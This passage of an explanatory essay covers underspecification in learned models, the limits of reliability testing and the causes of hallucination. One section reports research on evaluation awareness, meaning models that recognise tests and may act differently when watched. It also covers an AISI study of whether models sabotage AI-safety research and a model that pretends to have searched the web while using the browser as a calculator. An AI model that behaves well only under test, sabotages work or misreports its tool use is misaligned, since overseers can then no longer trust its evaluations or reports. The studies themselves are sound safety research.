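Makers of language models usually pretrain a model on a large body of text, then fine-tune it for particular uses. They can easily repeat the fine-tuning with new seeds, but repeating the pretraining is expensive. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, kept the expense down by using very small models and an artificial task. They pretrained 278 transformers, the type of network behind most language models, each with six layers and an internal width of 128 numbers, and changed only the seeds between runs. The training text gave facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but not their coordinates.

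They then taught each model a new task: given four cities, find the angle between the line joining the first two and the line joining the last two. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. To test generalisation, they mixed cities from the two groups and counted an answer within 10 degrees as correct.

All 278 models finished pretraining with losses within a 5% band, but their accuracy on mixed groups ranged from 7% to 50%. The median model got 89% right on new questions of the kind used in fine-tuning, so an ordinary held-out test would have missed most of the failures. Choosing the model with the lowest pretraining loss would hardly have helped either, because only two of the 27 models with the lowest losses were among the 15 that generalised best, about as many as a random pick of 27 would contain.

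To test whether even a 5% difference in loss mattered, Yang and Park took 266 of the models at the moment when each first reached almost exactly the same loss, and fine-tuned those versions for half as long. Accuracy still ranged from 8% to 45%. The fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less than the pretraining seed. Good results generally depended on the combination of starting values and order of examples, since replacing either with its counterpart from another run usually removed the advantage.

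The cause seems to be how a model represents the cities internally. In a separate version of the setup, accuracy rose from 17% to 90% when Yang and Park supplied the true coordinates throughout training, while shuffled coordinates made no difference. Training a poor model to imitate a good model's internal states also helped, but training it to imitate the outputs did not.

This is strong evidence that models with similar pretraining losses can differ greatly, but weak evidence about how much the most capable models differ. Yang and Park partly checked their findings on Pythia, a family of public language models with ten pretraining runs at each of several sizes. The models had to combine two facts, such as which city an invented person lives in and which country that city is in. After fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across the ten runs with 160 million adjustable parameters,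 and from 30% to 54% across the ten with 410 million. The spread did not shrink between these two sizes, but even the larger models are tiny by 2026 standards. Yang and Park say they do not know whether these differences between runs persist in larger-scale pretraining.

### How the cases change

Underspecification does harm when a model is used on cases that differ from those in its training data. Grote and colleagues describe a classification that separates natural changes, changes caused by the model itself, shortcuts and deliberate attacks. The categories overlap, because a shortcut is a weakness of the model that does damage only when something else changes.

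*Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* studied models that predict deaths around the time of surgery. During the first wave, the hospital performed fewer planned operations, its surgical patients were sicker, and anaesthetists began to record patients' fitness more carefully. Most of these changes faded after several months, but the more careful recording continued. The paper also cites a model that predicts admissions from an emergency department. After the pandemic began, the model's AUC fell, but another measure of its performance rose.

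A natural change in the data does not always make a model less accurate. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed a tool that predicts blood culture results from October 2021 to September 2022. The tool had not been trained on any Covid patients, and the study included 328 Covid cases, but the tool's average AUC was 0.78, in line with earlier results of 0.75 to 0.81. This would make sense if the signs the tool relied on still predicted blood culture results in the same way.

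Recent work on weather forecasting also suggests that learned models don't always fail outside the range of their data. An earlier study compared three AI models with a physics-based forecast on record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and concluded that the AI models had a structural weakness in extrapolating. *Beyond the record* (2026) argues in response that it would be fairer to test whether a forecast gives a record a meaningful probability, even if the forecast's average stays within the historical range. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports that, on this sort of test, AI models missed far fewer heat records than the leading physics-based system. The AI models may still have limits in extrapolating, but these evidently didn't make their heat forecasts worse than the physics-based ones.

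A model's predictions can also change the cases it is later used on, which researchers call performativity. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) uses real data from a setting where predictions helped decide who got job training. If a model predicts that someone will stay unemployed, and a course then helps that person find work, the prediction turns out wrong because somebody acted on it. A new model fitted to the later records might predict that similar people will find work easily, even without the course.

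*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) writes D(θ) for the data distribution that results from releasing a model with parameters θ. The user needs a low expected loss on D(θ), but a held-out test before release estimates the loss on the old distribution. Monitoring after release can also mislead. In the worst case that Rodemann and colleagues analyse, the people in the sample behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so checks on the sample overstate the model's accuracy in the population.

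Shortcuts are features that go with the right answer in training but not in other settings. Surgical ink is one. D'Amour and colleagues found another, the time of day of blood tests, in a model that uses the records of 703,782 American patients to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Hospitals do most routine blood tests in the morning, but staff may order extra tests at other times for patients who need closer watching. The time of a test therefore reflects the staff's judgement as well as the state of the patient's kidneys, and another hospital may schedule its tests differently.

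The team trained 15 versions of the kidney model, using three network designs and five seeds for each, and all scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on the main measure of accuracy. When the researchers moved the test records to other times of day and removed blood tests that did not bear directly on the diagnosis, the scores fell and spread further apart. Two versions that differed only in their seeds mostly changed their decisions at different points in the patients' records. Here the data allowed the shortcut without requiring it, unlike with the inked moles, where using the ink gave better scores.

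Deliberate manipulation is different because someone searches for the weakness. A spammer may misspell "lottery" until the filter lets the message through. An attacker can also change an image in ways that people cannot see but that cause serious errors. According to Grote and colleagues, the usual explanation is that networks use features that help prediction but that people cannot perceive. Chance also plays a part. In a simplified network they could analyse mathematically, D'Amour and colleagues showed that a small, carefully chosen change to the inputs could triple one network's error and hardly affect another with the same ordinary accuracy.

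### What narrows the gap

More varied data help most directly, because they can include the missing combinations. A few moles with irregular outlines and even colour would separate outline from colour, which thousands more of the usual kind could not do. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* offers some supporting evidence from hospitals. It reports that in its team's earlier work on delirium, sepsis and kidney injury, a more diverse patient population made models generalise better. But someone must anticipate which kinds of variety matter, and a new camera or disease may not exist yet when the data are collected.

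Stress tests allow the makers to choose between models with equal ordinary scores. D'Amour and colleagues found that doing well on one stress test often says little about doing well on another, so developers need a separate test for each behaviour they require. They also warn that a result belongs to the particular model tested, not to the method that produced it. A hospital that retrains its model should therefore repeat the stress tests, even if the data and the code are the same. (Any such test also assumes that the model behaves as it would in use, which may be false if it can tell that it is being tested.)

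The same caution applies to claims that one method is better than another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations to show that differences between seeds raise the amount of evidence needed to say that one medical-imaging model outperforms another. Training a model several times also helps reveal what the data leave open. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, imagines two learned thermometers that both pass the usual tests but disagree by an amount that varies with the temperature. She argues that this would undermine the claim that either one reliably measures temperature, however small its average error.

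Makers can also use expert knowledge to rule out some of the models that fit the data. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, predicted whether patients would be alive ten years after treatment for prostate cancer. Even with 68,345 training cases, their model's predicted chance of survival sometimes rose as the cancer became more advanced, with all else fixed. The team surveyed five clinicians and, after further discussion, identified nine features, such as age and tumour stage, for which a higher value should never raise the predicted chance of survival. They built these constraints into the training. The models with and without constraints both had an AUC of 0.77, but with only 100 or 200 training cases, the constrained models did better.

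The constraints did not change scores on the ordinary test, but this doesn't show that the clinicians were right, because the same test might not reveal a mistake they had made about some feature. Still, where the data fit two rules equally well, long clinical experience seems a better way to choose between them than a random seed.

D'Amour and colleagues argue that when underspecification is the main problem, adding constraints should not reduce ordinary accuracy, because some of the equally good models already satisfy them. Their kidney model fits this, since a version without the time stamps did just as well on the ordinary test. This gives makers a rough way to distinguish training data that leave the choice open from data that are misleading. If the score drops when they forbid a feature, using that feature improved the fit to the training data, and they should find out whether it is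 a shortcut like the ink or a real sign of disease. In the epidemic example, a separate study of how long patients stay infectious fixes D, which makes it possible to choose between the two forecasts.

### Does scale remove the problem?

One objection is that these are mostly small models trained on narrow data, and that larger models trained on far more data would settle on the same rule. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found some support for this in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. They took five training runs at each of five sizes of the Pythia language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and measured how much the runs differed in the probabilities they gave to the next word or part of a word. The runs' predictions diverged as the models began to use context. Later in training, the larger models' predictions slowly converged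 again, but those of the smallest never did.

The runs agreed well on common words and on words such as "the" and "of". But on rare words, they differed more after training than before it, when every model gave all words nearly equal probabilities. This is consistent with scale helping mainly where there are many examples. Facts that are too rare to learn cause a related problem.

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech-recognition model built on a language model with 2 billion parameters, using 460 hours of clear audiobook recordings and six random seeds. On held-out audiobook recordings, the share of words the six versions got wrong differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a more varied public collection of recordings, it differed by up to 8.57 points. The version that did best on the held-out audiobooks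 did worst on Common Voice. On another dataset, the error rate for Black speakers varied by 4.68 points between seeds, so a fairness report based on one version could be badly misleading.

With a language model of 8 billion parameters, the spread was 0.06 points on the audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice. The narrower spread may not be an improvement, because the team used only three seeds at this size, and three runs usually span a narrower range than six. Increasing the training data to 960 hours, with more varied recordings, had a clearer effect. The team had compared the effect of the seed with that of a deliberate design change, how much the model compresses the audio. The seed caused more variation than the design change in 23 of 30 comparisons on the smaller dataset, but in only 6 on the larger one. The amount of data alone does not explain this, because going from 100 to 460 hours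 of clear recordings had increased the variation between seeds.

The results from D'Amour and colleagues in 2020 were similarly mixed. BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on every stress test, and its copies differed less on pixelated images but more on low-contrast ones. So scale often makes models better and more consistent outside the training distribution, but in these experiments it did not eliminate the differences between seeds. The results can't reliably be used to estimate how much two versions of a frontier model would differ, since even the 8-billion-parameter model is far smaller than today's strongest systems.

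Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue from theory in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that scale will never remove the problem entirely, because any finite sample is consistent with many rules. Some inputs will therefore continue to produce errors as models and datasets grow. This seems right, but it does not establish whether those inputs will be common or harmful. A very large and varied dataset could make them too rare to matter for many purposes.

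Networks from different training runs could agree completely and still have learned the wrong rule. If most of the melanomas in a dataset have ink beside them, adding more photographs of the same kind strengthens the association between ink and cancer. A larger network trained on them may then rely on the ink, whatever random seed it starts from.

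## How much can testing prove?

Users who don't know which rule a model has learned can still observe what it does. Tests can put an upper limit on how often a tool fails. The sceptic's second premise, that finite tests do not close the gap, is right in that they cannot settle what the tool will do on a particular new case.

### The rule of three

Suppose a tool gets through n test cases without a failure, and each case is an independent draw from the population of cases it will meet in use. If the tool fails at a rate p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance shrinks as p grows, so we can ask at what failure rate a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

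(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a tool completes n trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 trials, that upper limit is about 1 in 1,000. Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any number of failures, gives a much wider margin of about 2.5 percentage points for the same 3,000 trials, so a record with no failures is unusually informative. A single failure would raise the upper limit to about 4.7/n, or 1 in 630.

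The 95% means that a tool with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or more would get through 3,000 trials without failing at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that this particular tool's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, because that chance also depends on what the tester knew before the test.

Doctors use the same rule when nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule but advises first checking how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects. Thoroughness matters in software testing too, because if testers notice only half of a tool's failures, the ceiling doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

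### One failure in a billion hours

The amount of testing needed depends on how reliable the software must be. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives two examples. The software in a protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had to fail no more than once in every 1,000 times the reactor needed it. By the rule of three, 3,000 trials without a failure would support the claim that it met this requirement. Software that controls an aircraft in flight might be required to fail no more than once in a billion flight hours.

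The second target requires three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, of NASA, concluded that no statistical method can avoid the need for this much testing, including methods that extrapolate from how quickly a program has improved so far.

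Simulation can shorten the wait. A hundred thousand computers running at normal speed would simulate three billion hours in about three and a half years. But the result would depend on how well the simulator reproduces turbulence, worn sensors and everything else that matters, and checking its accuracy to the same standard would take real flights.

Littlewood and Wright, two software reliability researchers, explain that when safety-critical software fails during a test, engineers usually have to find and remove the fault. The repaired program then needs a new failure-free test.

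### Adding other evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and a Bayesian calculation, unlike the rule of three, takes this knowledge into account. The assessor first gives a probability to every possible failure rate, then updates these probabilities as the results come in. But hardly anyone can justify a complete set of starting probabilities, and the conclusion depends heavily on them when the test produces few failures or none.

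Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, ask the assessor for much less, mainly one statement such as "I am 90% confident that the vehicle meets its engineering goal". Many sets of starting probabilities fit this statement. Their method, which they call conservative Bayesian inference, uses the set that makes the final conclusion as pessimistic as possible.

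Let ε be the failure rate that the engineers aimed for, θ the prior confidence that they achieved it, and p the higher failure rate that the assessor wants to rule out. When the test produces no failures, the most pessimistic case is that the vehicle only just meets the goal, with probability θ, or is only just worse than p, with probability 1 − θ. A vehicle only just worse than p is the hardest kind of bad vehicle to expose, because it has the best chance of a long clean run. To reach a final confidence c, the vehicle needs approximately

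n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

miles without a failure.

In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. Suppose the engineers aimed for a car a hundred times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that they succeeded needs 69 million miles, while one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

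An example with 1,000 hypothetical car designs shows where the 69 million comes from. Suppose 900 of them just meet the goal and 100 are very slightly worse than human drivers. About 893 of the good designs and about 47 of the bad ones would complete 69 million miles without a fatality. A design that passes this test therefore has a probability of 893/940, or 95%, of being a good one.

In this example, driving 69 million miles raised the assessor's confidence only from 90% to 95%, so the conclusion is little stronger than the reasons for the original 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop could provide those reasons. The backup would contain no learned parts, so engineers could verify it by conventional methods. An assessor would need some other reason to place the same initial confidence in a learned model without a backup.

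The method also cannot support any claim stronger than the engineering goal, however far the car drives. The assessor's statement gives no reason to think the car does better than the goal, so the most pessimistic case is always that it doesn't. As the claim p gets closer to the goal ε, the required mileage grows without limit.

### When the tool or its surroundings change

These calculations assume that the failure rate stays constant. A later paper, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), applies the assumption only to a finished vehicle in unchanging conditions. Thoroughly retraining a component or moving the car to another country can change which mistakes the car makes and how many its safety systems catch.

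Suppose a company has driven 275 million miles without a fatality, split equally among ten versions of its software. The newest version has driven only 27.5 million miles. Taken alone, its record supports an upper limit of about 11 fatalities per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate. To count the other versions' miles too, the company needs a reason to think the versions' failure rates are related. The 2020 paper gives a method in which an assessor states what is known about this relationship and, as before, assumes the worst about the rest.

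Networks that differ only in their random seeds can behave differently in conditions the ordinary test doesn't cover, so using the same code and data is not enough reason to trust the new version. A drop in how often human safety drivers take over is not enough either. The car may have improved, but the drivers may also have come to trust it too much to step in when they should.

### When the test cases differ from later use

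These ceilings, like any accuracy figure, hold only for cases similar to those in the test. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue that a reliability estimate for a learned component must account for its operational profile, a description of how people will use it.

A small gap in a test can matter more than the number of trials. Suppose a tool gets through 3,000 trials without a failure, but 1% of the cases it meets in use are of a kind the test left out. The tool might fail on every one of those, so the ceiling on its overall failure rate is about 1.1% instead of 0.1%. Running ten times as many trials on the kinds of case already tested would lower the ceiling only to 1.01%.

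The trials also have to be independent. A tester who asks a chatbot one question 3,000 times learns a lot about that question but very little about any other. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually good data on this. The exam, which a team at Google published in November 2026, has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four, each with one original and three variants that need the same skill.

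The team asked each of 18 models every question six times. From the results, they calculated how often a model would be right on a single try, and how often it would get a whole group right, meaning all four tries at each of its four questions. The table gives the five best models' scores in per cent. The last column shows what the group score would be if a model's errors fell at random over the 16 tries.

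| Model | One try | All 16 tries | All 16, if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 70 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 | 65 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 59 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 | 59 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 49 |

So models that were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try averaged 86% when they had to be right every time. Their scores were still much higher than those in the last column, because their errors clustered on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra got a few questions wrong nearly every time and the rest right nearly every time. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall in the group score came from questions a model never got right in six tries, and the other half from questions it got right only sometimes.

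A tester can find errors that a model makes every time by asking each question once. Intermittent errors are harder to find, since a model that gets a question wrong one time in six will still answer it correctly on a single try 83% of the time.

Success on one question also did not reliably predict success on its close variants. Among the twelve best models, most groups of four questions that had any errors had them on only one question. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while errors on the other three were rare. Someone who tested only those three would have seen few errors and could have wrongly expected the models to do well on the fourth.

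The 86% does not estimate how consistent these models are in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had already made at least one model fail. They did finish collecting the questions before any of the five models in the table came out. The exam also does not show that people are more consistent. People working without tools got 91% of the original questions right, but the team did not test them on repeats or variants.

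### Models that recognise a test

Even a perfect sample of cases is not enough to predict a model's behaviour in use if the model acts differently when it recognises a test. Exam-style wording or a suspiciously convenient scenario can reveal that it is being tested. The model might then behave better than it would in use because somebody is watching, or worse because nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

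More tests of the same kind cannot solve this problem, just as more photographs with a red corner pixel could not rule out the XOR rule. If the model can recognise every test as a test, the results fit a model that behaves well only when tested as well as they fit one that always behaves well.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. They showed 12 models a total of 746 transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. The models' AUC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

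These scores are approximate. The wording of the question could change a model's score by up to 0.08, and every model that judged conversations written by Claude models rated them as more like real use. More importantly, Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they do so unprompted and act on it. There is some reason to worry that they do, because Li and colleagues cite experiments in which strengthening or weakening a model's internal signals for "this is a test" changed its behaviour on safety tests. They recommend that developers publish evaluation-awareness scores beside their safety results.

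The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether models would sabotage research on AI safety. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as a research assistant at an AI company, while another model played the user and made up the results of any commands the assistant ran. Each task, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, gave the assistant chances to do the work badly on purpose. An automated grader flagged a few cases of sabotage, but people who checked a sample of them found only false alarms.

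To see whether the models could recognise the simulation, the team compared it with records of the Institute's own staff using a coding assistant. When the simulated tasks were ordinary ones from those records, the models could hardly tell the two apart, and the best model picked out the simulation only 62% of the time. But they could recognise the sabotage scenarios, often because the tasks were so sensitive.

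Souly and colleagues argue that this second kind of recognition may do less damage. A model given such a sensitive task in real use would probably suspect a test there too, so its behaviour in the test would still be representative. This is a good argument as long as real tasks would arouse as much suspicion as the simulated ones, but a model that had worked at a company for months might have much better evidence that its situation was real. The team also warns that a model might sabotage research only when it was very confident it would not be caught, and a short test may never create that confidence.

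Developers can check whether a model writes that it may be in a test, but this is an unreliable guide to whether it can recognise one. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, includes results from the UK Institute. Opus 4.6 mentioned the possibility of a test in 2.3% of its interactions, compared with about 11% for each of two earlier models. But when it had to pick which of two conversations was a test, it was right 80% of the time, while the earlier models were right 62% and 72% of the time.

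*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a similar gap in six smaller models whose internals anyone can examine. A simple measurement of each model's internal signals could separate test questions from real users' messages better than chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses to questions from an honesty test contained no hint that it suspected a test. The measurement may partly reflect differences in style between exam questions and ordinary messages. Still, when a model doesn't mention being tested, that is only weak evidence that it mistook the test for real use.

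Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for dangerous goals and deception, ran preliminary tests on Opus 4.6 in January 2026. It found no serious misbehaviour, but the model's output often included remarks that it was in a test. The UK Institute rarely saw such remarks, which may be because it used different scenarios. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about whether the model had the intended goals without substantial further experiments, which would have taken too long. It therefore gave no formal assessment and asked readers not to count its tests as evidence in either direction. This seems the right decision, because a formal assessment with no failures would have reassured many people.

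### Simulating real use

A more constructive response is to build the test from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), a team at OpenAI, describe a way to do this before releasing a new model:

1. Take a random sample of real conversations with the previous model and remove information that identifies the users.
2. Cut each conversation off just after one of the user's messages.
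3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, then count how often each known kind occurs.
5. After release, count again in real conversations and compare the results with the predictions.

The method turns a safety test into a forecast that can be proved wrong. The team tried it on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of ChatGPT models between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. For the last of these models, GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates.

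The simulation was good at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. When the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, it predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, cover only some of these kinds of misbehaviour. On those, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the older tests were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

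For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate on average than a much simpler forecast, which assumed that the rate of each kind of misbehaviour would stay as it had been for the previous model. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 kinds. Its advantage was in the rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it did better in 8 of 11 cases. Developers most need to know about those large changes, so the method is still useful, though nobody can tell beforehand which rates will change.

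The worst forecast was wrong by a factor of 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of this error to differences between the simulated and the real environment. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect copy of the real environment. The method did better at discovering the problem, since it would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it.

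Simulated conversations also look much less like tests. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. But in this comparison GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. Before a release, the new model has to continue conversations that an older model began, and Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remained even after replacing the last nine messages. A future model might learn to detect that another model wrote its earlier replies.

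Tools such as web browsers and code editors are another difficulty, because their results depend on the state of the world at the time. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. The team therefore had another model imitate the tools, and gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood then, and examples of real tool results. When a model was shown a real and a simulated transcript and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The method worked for coding tasks inside OpenAI, which had kept unusually full records of them.

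Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use public collections such as WildChat, a set of conversations from 2023 and 2024. When the team used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more often, they were right 64% of the time, which is better than chance.

The rule of three still limits what these tests can show. Suppose a disastrous failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including the failure, and a clean result would show only that the rate is probably below 3 in a million, thirty times the true rate. A product that handles a billion conversations would have about a hundred such failures. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where trouble is likely, then correcting for the bias. That could help with dangers people can anticipate,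 but if a new ability makes a new failure possible, old conversations may contain nothing that would trigger it.

### What a clean record supports

If a tool passes every trial in a test, the results support an upper limit on how often that version fails in a specified way under specified conditions. No number of trials can establish that a spam filter "is safe", because the claim is too vague. But 3,000 trials without a failure can support the claim that this version of the filter junks fewer than 1 in 1,000 genuine messages in English-language mailboxes like those in the test. The sceptic's second premise is therefore false for many everyday tools.

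How many trials a user needs depends on how much a failure costs. Suppose each use of a tool saves £1 and each failure costs £1,000. The tool is worth using if it fails less than once in 1,000 uses, and about 3,000 trials without a failure are enough to show this with 95% confidence. If a failure costs £10 million, the user needs about 30 million such trials. There may be many past cases to test a tool that sorts mail or reads scans, but many high-stakes design choices have few. Suppose a model had judged correctly whether each of a company's 20 previous products was ready for release. At 95% confidence, its error rate could still be as high as about 14%, and even that limit would hold only if the next product resembled the earlier ones.

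## Can a model tell when it does not know?

Testing can show how often a tool is wrong, but not which of its answers are wrong. If a tool that is right 90% of the time also marked its doubtful answers, users could check those and rely on the rest. The model's confidence would then be a reason, besides its record, to believe an answer, and the sceptic's third premise would be false.

Language models often give no warning when they do not know an answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

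### Facts that follow no pattern

A model can learn to spell because the same patterns recur throughout its training text. But nothing about a person's name indicates their birthday, so a model that has never seen the date can only guess, and it will be wrong 364 times in 365. Kalai and colleagues use this argument to derive a lower limit on the errors of a base model, a language model that has been pretrained but not trained further.

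Their argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are true ones from the training text, which we assume contains no errors, and half are falsehoods picked at random from a list of E plausible ones. Any language model can take this quiz, because it gives every statement a probability. We count its answer as "true" if the probability is above 1/E, and as "false" otherwise. The model can make two kinds of mistake:

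- **It accepts a falsehood.** Each falsehood makes up 1/(2E) of the quiz, but the model writes this one with a probability above 1/E. So it writes such falsehoods at least twice as often as it meets them in the quiz.
- **It rejects a truth.** Suppose the truths it rejects make up 30% of the training text, and therefore 15% of the quiz. A base model imitates its training text, so about 30% of what it writes should also be statements with a probability of 1/E or less. Few of these can be true, because there are far fewer truths than falsehoods. Nearly all of that 30% must be false.

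Either way, the model's error rate in writing is at least about double its error rate in the quiz. The exact result is

writing errors ≥ 2 × (quiz errors) − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of true statements. The last term, δ, measures how badly the model imitates its training text. It is the difference between the share of the text, and the share of the model's own output, that consists of statements with a probability above 1/E. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model that gave these statements too much or too little probability in total could reduce its loss by rescaling them.

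To apply this to birthdays, we need to know how often the model will have to write about someone whose birthday it has never seen. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these are the only mention of a particular person's birthday. If we remove one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't include that person. So about 20% of further mentions should also be about people whose birthdays the model hasn't seen. This way of estimating what a sample has missed goes back to Alan Turing.

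A base model that writes about birthdays the way its training text does will therefore have to make up about 20% of them, nearly all of them wrong. The formal bound is slightly lower, to allow for lucky guesses and chance in the sample. With 99% probability, a model with a billion training examples and δ at zero has an error rate of at least 18.9%. Adding texts that say "date unknown" doesn't remove the problem, since the model will imitate those only as often as they occur.

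Experiments support the main prediction. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found in controlled simulations that the hallucination rate rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples halved hallucinations in some cases, but it also made the model match its data less closely. The theorem allows for this, because a larger δ lowers the minimum hallucination rate.

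The limit is not useful for facts that the text repeats, such as the capitals of countries, which models rarely get wrong. Error rates can also be well above the limit for other reasons. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it processes text in chunks instead of letters. A related model, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D.

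### Abstaining instead of guessing

None of this proves that every system must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would not. It uses a database of questions with known answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. The limit does not rule this out because the system's δ is large. For example, obituaries give dates of birth and seldom say that the date is unknown, so a system that abstains whenever it lacks a date produces text unlike real obituaries.

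The title of an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, can mislead because "calibrated" there means that a model's output matches the statistics of its training text. A model can depart from those statistics and still give accurate estimates of how likely its answers are to be right, which is what a user needs.

Later stages of training could teach a model to abstain, but most tests discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A model that guesses an unknown birthday gets 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than the zero it would get for answering "I don't know".

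Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses L points and "I don't know" still scores zero. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect p − L(1 − p) points for giving it. This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). If we want the model to answer only when its confidence exceeds some threshold t, we set L/(1 + L) equal to t, which gives

L = t/(1 − t).

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. The spam filter's threshold of 10/11 comes from the same arithmetic.

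Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, another model grades the answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest a lower grade for an unhelpful "I don't know" than for a fair answer with hallucinations.

Penalising errors can change which model looks better. The journal version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), compares two older OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but if each correct answer earned 1 point and each error lost 1 point, it would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini would score −5.

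The team also told four leading models of the time, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, how it would score errors and abstentions. The models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but not enough. With penalties equivalent to 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

One simple safeguard was to have the model answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. When the question did not mention scoring, this reduced Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but also reduced its right answers from 71% to 61%. The method catches only errors that vary between attempts. In *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra got a few questions wrong nearly every time, and two identical mistakes would pass the check.

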